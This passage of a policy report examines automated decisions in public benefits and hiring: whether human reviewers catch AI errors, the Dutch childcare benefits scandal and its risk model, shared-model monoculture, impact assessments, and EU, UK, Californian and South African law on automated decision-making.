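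Good review requires enough time. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, half of the images came with a time limit. Time pressure did not make wrong reversals more common, but it made experts rely more on the AI and moved their estimates further from the truth. Lijo also had an AI model review drafts that contained errors. It caught 32% of the errors with one check, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Human reviewers may behave differently, but they will miss any error in a part of the file they don't open.

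Another option is to have the officer decide before seeing the system's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduced over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still gave up some correct answers. For the agency's flagged cases it should cost almost nothing extra, because the €20 review already pays for a full decision. The system's answer could be hidden until the officer has recorded one, and a second officer could review cases where the two answers differ.

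Deciding whole cases also keeps people in practice. In one before-and-after study that Sánchez reviews, doctors' detection rate for growths in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study's design can't rule out other causes, but an agency that depends on officers to correct its software has reason to watch for the same decline.

Reviewers also need the power to change the result. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* says the ICO's test requires someone with the authority and competence to do this before the decision takes effect. The case for this condition is mostly logical and legal, since a reviewer without authority can't correct anything. Green's examples of judges show that authority isn't enough. People may notice an error and still leave it alone. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos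 and then checked an AI's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts tended to disagree with the planted errors, but they revised their own ratings about as often after a wrong AI rating (21%) as after a correct one (17%).

Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether review works. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, 55% of those off by four points compared with 29% of those off by two.

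Both rates affect the total number of errors. If the agency's officers performed like this on the 20,000 flagged renewals, and acted on every objection, they would miss 3,360 of the system's 6,000 errors and wrongly overrule 1,400 of its 14,000 correct answers. Including the unflagged cases, there would be 8,760 errors, more than officers make on their own. To get down to the 2,000 errors that the referral plan assumes for flagged cases, they could, for example, catch 80% of the system's errors and wrongly overrule fewer than 6% of its correct answers.

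The agency could mix planted files into the normal work every month, as long as it removes them before any payment changes. If officers catch 44 of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 34% and 54%. The files should include faults in the underlying data, such as averaged wages, because Michigan's investigators missed those.

### Minutes per case

Before an organisation relies on human review, it can work out how long each reviewer will have:

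minutes per case = reviewers × working minutes per reviewer ÷ cases to review

With no system, the agency's officers need about 18.5 minutes to decide each renewal, or about 61,700 hours a year for 200,000 renewals. AI advice may not save much of that time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors in the GPT-4 trial spent 519 seconds on a case with the model and 565 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

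Suppose the agency keeps five reviewers, each with 1,500 hours a year for this work, or 450,000 minutes in total. If they must approve every renewal, they can spend 2.25 minutes on each. To spend the full 18.5 minutes on each, the agency would need about 41 reviewers, as many as it would need without the system.

If the five reviewers see only the 20,000 flagged renewals, they have 22.5 minutes for each. But if the flagged cases include all 10,000 of the unusual renewals that take three hours, the average review takes 95 minutes. The agency would then need about 21 reviewers, and five could keep up only by accepting most of the system's answers.

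## Political, social and economic effects beyond the people decided about

When reviewers fall behind and accept wrong answers, they harm other people as well as the claimants. The claimants' children go without, a landlord waits for the rent, an advice charity spends an afternoon on the letter, and a tribunal has to hear the appeal. Economists call these external effects because they fall on people other than the organisation making the decision and the person it concerns. External effects can also be good. For example, a faster decision may save the charity time.

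An organisation's own assessment tends to miss effects beyond the people decided about because they don't appear in its accounts. Suppose each wrong renewal does the claimant €1,500 of harm. The benefits agency's original system saves €3.8 million a year and makes 2,000 extra errors, which do claimants €3.0 million of harm, so automation has a net benefit of €0.8 million. If each error also costs other people €1,000, automation has a net loss of €1.2 million. The agency could therefore reach the wrong answer by honestly comparing its savings with the harm to claimants alone.

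### Making the organisation pay

The law can move some of the loss back. If victims can claim compensation, the organisation has a reason to prevent errors, but how strong a reason depends on how many of them are ever paid:

expected payment per error = average harm × share of victims who win compensation × share of the loss it covers

If each error does €5,000 of harm, 12% of victims win (the share in the earlier appeals example) and compensation covers 70% of the loss, the agency would pay €420 per error on average. The 2,000 extra errors would cost it €0.84 million, so it would still automate to save €3.8 million.

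One remedy is to raise the award when few victims claim. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue for setting the award at the harm divided by the probability that the wrongdoer has to pay. If that probability is 12%, each successful claimant would receive about eight times their loss, which most European courts would not allow.

Liability works worst when losses are small, hidden or more than the firm can pay. Hardly anyone will spend €200 to recover €120, so if a fault costs 100,000 people €120 each, most of the €12 million goes unclaimed. Group actions help with small losses, as they eventually did after Robodebt, but not with hidden ones, such as when a job applicant never learns that software ranked them too low for anyone to read their application. The law may also not cover the type of loss. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from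 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so a wrongly refused loan would normally fall outside it.

If a firm has €2 million in assets and its software has a 1% chance each year of doing €50 million of harm, the expected harm is €500,000 a year. The firm can't lose more than €2 million, so its own expected loss is only €20,000 a year. Compulsory insurance would correct this if the premium reflected the full €500,000. But insurers need past claims to set that premium, and the business is unattractive to them because one defect can lead hundreds of customers to claim at once.

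Governments rarely go bankrupt, but they pay compensation with taxpayers' money. The department that made the saving may hardly notice.

### Political effects: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands gives working parents an allowance for childcare. Under a 2005 law, the tax administration paid it in advance, based on the parents' estimate, and checked it later. Parents had to prove that they had paid their own share of the cost. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts, wrote its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) at the request of the Dutch parliament. The opinion describes how the tax administration interpreted the law as "all or nothing". If parents couldn't document their hours or their contribution, they had to repay the whole year's allowance, even if they had acted in good faith. These repayments could be about €30,000 a year, for several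 years.

The Council of State, which advises on bills and is the highest court for most administrative cases, warned against passing the law without a hardship clause. A body representing the judiciary warned that such a clause could cause frequent appeals. Parliament passed a clause so narrow that it was of little use, and did not fix it until 2020.

In 2013 the public learned that a criminal scheme had brought people to the Netherlands to claim housing and healthcare subsidies and then sent them home. The scheme did not involve childcare subsidies, but politicians demanded a tougher approach to all fraud. A later inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, found that the house itself had driven the harsh policy and neglected its duty as a lawmaker.

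The tax administration set up a team to look for people who helped others commit fraud. The team assumed that 80% of the parents it dealt with were "bad". In its best-known case, officials stopped the allowance for whole groups of parents who used one childminding agency, and eventually found no fraud. Between 2012 and 2019, officials labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as guilty of malice or gross negligence. In 94% of these cases the label was unjustified, for instance because nobody had recorded a reason.

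One father, a chef, had to repay €60,000. He told DW that the authorities took his refrigerator, his car and 40% of his salary, and that the strain contributed to his divorce (*Dutch government resigns over child benefits scandal*, 2021).

Several institutions could have stopped this earlier. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax administration appealed and the Council of State upheld "all or nothing" until October 2019. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. That same year Sandra Palmen, the tax administration's chief legal adviser, described serious problems in an internal memo, which Parliament did not receive in full until December 2020.

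The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, though DW reports that polls still showed two-thirds of the public approving of the government, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte went on to lead the next one. The more serious political damage was to the country's ways of correcting its government. Parliament had voted for the law, ministers' staff had withheld a warning from Parliament, and the court that should have protected parents took years to do so.

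### What the risk model did

The algorithm used in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal was discriminatory, but it probably caused less of the harm than accounts of the scandal often suggest. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), for example, attributes false accusations against tens of thousands of parents to racial profiling built into the system's design.

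Each month from April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored applications for childcare and rent allowances before payment, and staff checked those with the highest risk of errors. The model did not decide who was entitled to money. According to the benefits agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the model picked out almost 93,000 applications from just over 80,000 people. Staff reduced or stopped the allowance in 60% to 70% of these applications. Only 3,700 cases led to a formal objection, or about one for every 16 reductions.

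A government analysis, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, compares the childcare claimants the model selected with all claimants:

| | Selected by the model | All claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| Average income of the applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| With a partner | 23% | 86% |

By these figures, a claimant without Dutch nationality was about six times as likely to be selected as one with it. The model used nationality as an input, which the data protection authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. The model also considered income and other facts that differ between the groups, so the nationality input doesn't explain all of the sixfold difference.

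About 5,500 of the people the model selected had been recognised as victims of the scandal by January 2024. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims in all, so the model had selected roughly one in eight. The real share may be somewhat higher, because the count of 5,500 is two years older. Staff also passed the scores to other enforcement teams, including the one that helped start the group investigations, so the model could have affected people it never selected.

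The agency also examined whether staff treated the selected people more harshly than people picked in other ways, and it seems they didn't. When a selected childcare claimant failed to answer a letter fully, staff sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases, compared with 14 of 197 in the comparison group. But the agency's own employees collected the data, though two professors checked the work. The comparison group for rent allowance also turned out to be unsuitable. Even if staff treated the selected people no worse than others, those people still faced a harsh system.

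Even Amnesty's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a "small" but important part of the scandal. The model made poor and foreign claimants more likely to be checked, while the law and the officials who applied it made a small mistake ruinous. An assessor who looked only at the software would have found that people made every decision and that a high score led at worst to a delay and a manual check. The assessor would have seen the danger only by asking what happened to people after the check.

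### The cost of putting it right

By the end of 2025, the government had spent about €6.9 billion on repair, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of written answers from the state secretary. This is about €158,000 per recognised victim, although the average victim had received about €40,400 after the main review of their case. Other spending includes private debts, further damages, help from municipalities and the repair organisation itself, which had the equivalent of 2,320 full-time staff in early 2025. The government expects to need up to €11.6 billion in total.

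The redress process has had errors too. A quick first check rejected 14,805 parents whom the full review later recognised as victims, about a third of the total. The state secretary now responsible is Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo. The government hopes to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027, but Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation, which settles about 300 claims a month, would have to settle at least 675 a month to meet that deadline.

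Taxpayers are paying for all of this through the general budget. Liability has also been slow to extend to people outside the original decisions. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one mother, as Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports. The state had argued that the children had already received a payment under a special scheme and that its liability to their mother did not extend to them.

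The court agreed that the rules broken in the mother's case protected her as the applicant, not her children. But it found that the state also had a duty of care to the children, because it could have foreseen what eight years of large recoveries would do to a family. The court stressed that the case was exceptional and has not yet set the damages. Members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling a week later (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). The ruling matters for anyone assessing a new system, because an organisation that could have foreseen the effect on a claimant's family may owe them a duty of care even if they are not named on the form.

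### Social effects: people who stop claiming

Someone who hears that a neighbour had to repay €60,000 may decide that an allowance isn't worth the risk. If 1% of the 200,000 claimants in the running example gave up a benefit worth €4,000 a year, the agency would record a saving of €8 million a year. Taxpayers would keep that money, but the legislature had meant it for those 2,000 people.

The best measurement of this kind comes from Indiana, which handed much of its welfare administration to IBM starting in 2007. The company replaced local caseworkers with call centres and online applications in about two-thirds of the state's counties, so researchers could compare them with the rest. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) found that a year after the change, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash assistance and 4% in Medicaid.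 People who dropped out at renewal tended to be needier. The likely cause was extra paperwork rather than fear, and some who left may not have been eligible.

Fear of a system can change the behaviour of people it doesn't target. Under the American programme Secure Communities, the federal government checked the fingerprints of everyone arrested by local police against immigration records. *Fear and the Safety Net* (Alsan and Yang, 2018) found that Hispanic citizens, who could not be deported, became less likely to take up food stamps and health insurance as the programme spread. The fall was larger where many households included non-citizens.

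Lost trust can also spread from one institution to others. *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (Brayne, 2014) found that Americans who had been in contact with the criminal justice system were less likely to deal with hospitals, banks and other institutions that keep formal records. People who have been arrested differ from other people in many ways, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the two studies that followed a policy as it spread. None of the three studies tested a decision model, but an agency could look for a similar effect by comparing renewal rates in the areas that get a new system first with those in areas still waiting.

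Among Dutch parents with repair claims, 12% of those who went through the main review gave the process a failing mark, compared with 41% of those who went through an objection. People who have lost a dispute with an office are bound to be less happy with it, but these were also the parents whom the repair most needed to win back.

### Economic effects: work that moves elsewhere

Automation can also move work to organisations that had no part in the decision to automate. Suppose an advice charity helps a third of the 4,500 people whose payments the benefits system wrongly stops, and each case takes four hours. The charity would need four more full-time advisers, and the agency's business case does not include them.

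The Dutch repair shows how large the burden on courts and other public bodies can become, though slow human work caused most of it. In cases about lateness alone, courts ordered the repair organisation 17,937 times to decide by a certain date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. The committee that advises on objections took 21 weeks on average, although the law normally allows 12 weeks for the entire decision. Municipalities have to help victims recover, and three of those with many victims still had waiting lists in March 2026. The judiciary's representatives had warned that a hardship clause could cause frequent appeals, but the courts received thousands of extra cases even though there was no such clause.

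Automation can also leave the agency with too few staff to decide renewals when the system fails. The agency would need about 41 officers to decide all 200,000 renewals by hand. If it keeps five and the software is out of action for eight weeks, about 30,800 renewals arrive and the officers can decide only about 3,700, so about 27,000 households have to wait.

The agency could count this risk in its own plan, but it is less likely to consider how its choice affects other agencies. An office whose automated system breaks down can borrow experienced officers from another office, unless every office has let its officers go. Each office that saves money by letting officers go therefore makes the others' emergency plans a little worse, and no single office's assessment would show this effect.

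### When every organisation uses the same model

Some harms arise only when many organisations make the same choice. Suppose ten employers each reject 20% of suitable applicants by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same software with the same settings, the chance is 20%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so auditing a single employer would not reveal the difference.

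Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an employer who rejects someone for an arbitrary reason doesn't necessarily wrong them, since the person can try elsewhere. The moral problem arises when the same arbitrary rule shuts someone out of a large part of the labour market, because they then have few other places to apply. They suggest adding some randomness to decisions so that the same people don't always lose. A rejection by chance would be hard to explain to the applicant, although a lottery between nearly equal candidates seems easier to defend than one that includes weak candidates.

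Sharing a model can also leave employers worse off. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan describe two firms that hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available. Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. Each firm's own staff rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared software does so 60% of the time. Under one of the paper's standard models of ranking errors, each firm does better with the software, whatever the other does. Yet their two hires are worth a combined 4.47 on average when both firms use the software, and 4.48 when both rely on staff.

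This happens because the second firm gets the runner-up from a list that may already be wrong, whereas its own staff would have given it a second opinion. The loss here is tiny and disappears once the software reaches about 61%. The result shows only that a more accurate tool can lead to worse hiring overall, not that shared software is usually worse.

Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this:

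homogenisation = share of people whom every system gets wrong ÷ share expected if errors were independent

If three systems are each wrong about 10% of people and their errors are independent, all three will fail about 0.1% of people. If all three actually fail 2%, the ratio of observed to expected shared failures is 20. In the researchers' experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Building on the same underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. A 2023 study by many of the same researchers, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning*, examined commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text. Shared failures were more common than expected by chance, and when one company improved its system, the people whom all of the systems had failed rarely benefited.

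A high ratio doesn't prove that sharing caused the failures, because everyone may misread the same blurred photograph. Human recruiters can also share a prejudice, so the fair baseline is the homogenisation among them rather than perfect independence.

Buying from different suppliers may not be enough to avoid the problem. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would do so a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and found that models used as judges give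 higher scores to models similar to themselves. An employer that uses a second language model to check the first may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects.

Applicants can also benefit when all employers share one ranking. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that more of the applicants who get a job then get their first choice, and that people who can send more applications gain less of an advantage from doing so. Whether an applicant is better off depends partly on how the ranking treats them and how much risk they can bear.

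In financial markets, similar models can harm people who have never dealt with the firms using them. In August 2007, several American funds using similar statistical strategies suddenly lost money. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, concluded that one large fund had probably sold its holdings quickly, which lowered the prices of shares that the others also held and made them sell too. A simple version of such a strategy, tested on the same days, lost money on 7, 8 and 9 August and recovered most of it on the 10th. A fund that tested its model only on past prices would have missed the danger, because it depended on what competitors owned.

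### Assessments that include wider effects

Three recent methods cover effects beyond the person decided about. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. HUDERIA is a voluntary method that a committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted in November 2024. ISO/IEC 42005 is a 2025 international standard on assessing the impact of AI systems.

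| | What the assessor has to describe | Who answers | Can a bad answer stop the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rights assessment | How, how long and how often the organisation will use the system; which people and groups it is likely to affect; the risks to them; human oversight; what happens if the risks materialise | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Not by itself; the organisation notifies a regulator of the results but needs no approval |
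| HUDERIA | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, by scale, scope, reversibility and probability | The project's own team, after consulting affected people | Only if the organisation or a national law makes it binding; an early step asks whether AI is a suitable solution at all |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Foreseeable benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society, including from misuse | Whoever the organisation appoints | Only under its own rules; the standard advises it to set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses |

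The EU duty was due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The earlier date applies to this duty. Even then, an ordinary private employer that uses software to sort applicants will not have to do the assessment, although hiring is where shared models could shut people out most completely.

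HUDERIA comes closest to covering the political effects because it treats democracy and the rule of law as things a system can damage, but it is also the easiest of the three to ignore. The ISO standard gives guidance and contains no requirements, so a company can't violate it. None of the three has anything like Canada's scored questionnaire, in which a higher score brings stricter safeguards.

An EU-style assessment of the Dutch model would have required naming the groups likely to be affected, which could have exposed the model's use of nationality. The answer about human oversight would have been reassuring, since staff made every decision. The assessor might have missed the "all or nothing" rule, depending on how far beyond the software they looked.

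### Whether distant effects are too speculative to count

Almost any project might reduce trust or burden a charity, so anyone who dislikes a project can invent a distant harm large enough to block it, and its supporters can invent distant benefits just as easily. Assessors might also count the same loss twice, once as a claimant's missing rent and again as the landlord's. These are good reasons not to add a guessed figure to the total as if someone had measured it.

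Those reasons don't justify entering zero, because zero is also a guess. The organisation can instead use scenario methods, which describe a specific chain of events, including who would be harmed, through what steps, and what the first sign would be. For example, the software doubles the number of stops, appeals rise from 700 to 1,400 a year, and the tribunal's waiting time passes 40 weeks. Somebody at the tribunal could say whether that is realistic, whereas "This could damage democracy" is too vague to be a scenario. The organisation can also watch for the first sign after launch.

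Threshold methods apply the earlier break-even calculation to effects that nobody can estimate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended this approach for government decisions. In the opening example, automation was ahead by €0.8 million a year. If each eligible person who gives up claiming suffers a net loss of €2,000, 400 such people would cancel that advantage. That is 0.2% of claimants, and Indiana's programmes lost between 4% and 24%, so the agency can tell without a precise forecast that its margin is thin.

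The same method works for a rare disaster, with less certainty. If a scandal would cost €500 million to repair, an annual chance above 0.16%, or about one in 625, would cancel the advantage. Nobody knows whether the real chance is higher, because nobody has counted the schemes that ran for years without trouble. But the agency can raise this threshold by limiting the damage. If the automatic halt described earlier limits a fault to 450 people, repair would cost about €71 million even at the Dutch cost of €158,000 each, which is far too high for a few missed payments. The system would then remain worthwhile unless the annual chance of a disaster exceeded about one in 90.

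## What the law allows to be decided without a person

A benefits agency can conclude that automation is worthwhile, even after counting its wider effects, and still find that the law forbids it. European data protection law sets a threshold rather than a formula for comparing savings with harm. If a decision affects a person seriously enough, software may not make it alone, or may do so only if the person gets certain rights.

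*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces legal limits on automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging people's behaviour by automated processing alone. The European Union extended the restriction to other kinds of decision in 1995.

### Article 22, part by part

The current EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers a decision only if the decision passes all three parts of this test:

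| Part of the test | Inside Article 22 | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| A decision about a person | Stopping a claimant's benefit | Refusing a loan to a company |
| Based solely on automated processing | A scoring model refuses a loan and nobody looks at the file | A loan officer weighs the score against other evidence and decides |
| Legal or similarly significant effects | Cancelling someone's contract | Recommending the wrong jacket |

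A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual position. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, and the GDPR gives only two examples: automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention.

In 2017, Europe's data protection authorities read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition. If it only gave people a right to object, a company could automate any decision until somebody objected. The authorities also wrote that human involvement must be more than "a token review".

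The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits agency would normally need a law, such as the German provisions that allow fully automated decisions where the agency has no judgement to exercise. A lender would probably rely on the contract exception, and would have to show that automation is necessary and not just cheaper.

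An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must also, at a minimum, let people ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. To use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, the organisation needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

### When a score counts as the decision

Many organisations buy predictions. If a credit bureau calculates a score and a bank refuses the loan, the bureau can argue that it decided nothing, and the bank can argue that an employee made the decision. If both arguments succeeded, Article 22 would apply to neither of them.

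The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The bureau then needs one of the three exceptions, even though it doesn't decide who gets a loan.

There is no agreed percentage for "strongly". Suppose a bank's staff refuse 97 of every 100 applicants who score below the cut-off. They may be following the score or reaching the same answer from the rest of the file. The bank could find out by hiding the score from staff on a few hundred applications. If they then refuse only 60 of every 100 applicants below the cut-off, the score was causing many of the refusals.

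People also need to know how the software reached its answer. In February 2025 the court ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that considers these a trade secret must put that claim to the authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer. Three months later an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

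### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making. According to the European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 for suspected fraud or for customer ratings that were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the suspension became permanent.

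The authority found that this broke the prohibition in Article 22, and that Uber had also not told drivers enough about it. Uber has since stopped the violations. It has appealed the fine, and no court has made a final ruling yet.

*Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that the decisions met the test because they were made with a "complete absence of human intervention" and because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money on the platform.

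Uber disputes part of this, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours or accepting trips without meaning to complete them, were usually brief, and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

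If that number is right, having a person check all 126 drivers' cases would have cost only about €2,500, at the €20 a case used for the benefits agency. There may have been far more temporary suspensions, but the authority has not published a count, according to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, not the drivers' losses. The fine is about 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover, and the maximum is 4%. Basing fines on turnover partly solves the problem that few victims win compensation. Even a 1% chance of such a fine is an expected cost of €8.25 million, enough to pay for more than 400,000 reviews at €20 each.

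But the fine came roughly six years after a French human rights organisation complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. It also depended on drivers finding out what the software was doing. A Swiss digital-rights group, PersonalData.io, helped them seek data about the software's decisions and is now preparing a class action for compensation.

### Whether the EU will change the rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to cut the cost of complying with EU digital law. It would have reworded Article 22 as a permission with certain conditions. A company could also have called automation necessary for a contract even if a person was able to make the decision, so a lender would no longer have had to explain why its staff couldn't make it.

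Member states have resisted the change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that the change to Article 22 appeared to be gone from an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate. Governments kept revising the text, so that removal may not be final. By June, the text would amend fourteen articles of the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026).

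The Council agreed its position in October, but negotiations can start only when Parliament has agreed its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, counts over 1,000 amendments on data protection and electronic privacy from members of Parliament. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form, and EU leaders' aim of finishing by the end of 2026 looks optimistic.

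The proposal also includes an amendment that could matter as much. It would let organisations refuse, or charge for, requests for personal data that they judge abusive (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Most people who discover that software made a decision about them do so through such requests. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports a trade union institute's study which concludes that the package weakens workers' data rights, and notes that Uber drivers had used these requests to defend theirs. If drivers can't find out that no person was involved in a decision, a strict Article 22 is of little use to them.

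### The United Kingdom allows most automated decisions

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with four new articles. An organisation may now let software make most significant decisions alone if it provides safeguards. These must let people get information about the decision, make representations, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result.

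A British lender therefore no longer has to prove that automation is necessary for the contract. A disability benefit is different, because the decision normally uses health data. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the data protection regulator, explains that decisions based even partly on such sensitive data still need one of three justifications:

- the decision rests entirely on the person's explicit consent
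- it is necessary for a contract and meets a public-interest condition
- the law requires or authorises it and it meets a public-interest condition

UK law now lists some public-interest purposes for which an organisation can use personal data without weighing the effect on the people concerned. An organisation can't rely on this list for a significant decision that software makes alone.

Under the draft, a decision's significance depends on context. The areas to consider include money, jobs, health, housing and education. If refusing a €900 refund would seriously affect only some customers and the retailer can't confidently tell which, the ICO advises giving all customers the safeguards.

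### What counts as meaningful human involvement

The British safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved, so organisations need to know what "meaningfully" means. The ICO's draft sets out five criteria, which it calls non-exhaustive. The failures in this table are examples from the benefits agency:

| What the reviewer should do or have | How an officer could fall short |
|---|---|
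| Review the decision when this can still affect the outcome | The officer sees the file after the payment has stopped |
| Be able to influence the outcome | The officer can add a comment but the software ignores it |
| Have discretion and authority to change the decision | Managers tell officers to accept every recommendation |
| Understand the system's logic, limits and risks | The officer doesn't know that the software averages wages |
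| Take account of the relevant data | The officer sees only a "high risk" label |

A reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. If the agency's officers recheck 200 of the 3,846 renewals each week, they may discover a fault quickly, but software alone still decides the other 3,646. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement either. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

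These criteria have awkward results for some sensible designs. Under the referral plan, the agency would have to provide safeguards for the 180,000 renewals that the system decides, even though the plan produces fewer errors than officers do. The criteria would also cover software that can only approve claims, since the ICO counts approving a benefit as a legal effect.

The draft would make it harder for HMRC to defend its position that staff, not software, suspended Child Benefit payments. The staff's involvement would fail the third criterion if they had no discretion to keep paying a family whose travel record looked doubtful.

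An officer could also meet all five criteria and still miss many of the system's mistakes, as reviewers often do in experiments. The draft describes what a reviewer must be able to do and consider, but it doesn't set a minimum time per case or require reviewers to catch a certain share of mistakes, so an agency can pass the legal test without showing that its reviewers protect people from those mistakes.

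The criteria could still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the 31 March guidance as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice.

### Whether officials must look into the advice they follow

Once an official is meaningfully involved, the new safeguards no longer apply, however much the official relied on the software. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that an older rule of English public law fills part of this gap by requiring a public authority to take reasonable steps to get the information it needs for its decision.

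The rule comes from a dispute over grammar schools in Tameside in the 1970s. A newly elected council wanted to keep them, but the education secretary ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he hadn't found out whether it could manage reasonably well without those teachers. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, thought the education secretary had not informed himself adequately.

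Huq would apply the same duty to an official who follows an AI recommendation. Besides checking the facts of the individual case, the authority would have to inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable, and to inquire further the more it relies on the system. In Michigan, anyone who asked how the software calculated weekly wages would have learned that it averaged quarterly totals. At the benefits agency, officers should at least know that the system gets 30% of the flagged renewals wrong.

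The duty leaves it mainly to the authority to decide what to look into, and a decision isn't unlawful just because more inquiry would have been sensible. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this test is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can be, because a system's reliability may become central to a decision that depends heavily on its advice.

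That seems right in principle, but it is an argument about how judges should extend the rule. It also concerns only public authorities, so a bank's loan officer would have no such duty. A claimant would also have to take the authority to court, and few people could do that over a few weeks' benefit payments.

### California and South Africa

California regulates "automated decisionmaking technology" through its privacy law, under rules its regulator finalised in July 2025. From 1 January 2027, businesses will have to notify people before using it for a significant decision, and will usually have to let them opt out or appeal to a person. The rules are closer to Britain's than to the EU's, because a business may automate a decision without first qualifying for an exception.

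South Africa's High Court has tested automation against the constitution. In May 2020 the government introduced a relief grant, worth R370 (about US$23) a month, for people with no income and no other grant. *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), Wits University's interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, reports that regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications. Software checked government databases and applicants' bank accounts, and in many cases the regulations treated its result as definitive.

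One criterion was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit. The software could treat a deposit as income even if it was a loan or money the applicant was collecting for someone else. An applicant who wanted to appeal had to do that online too.

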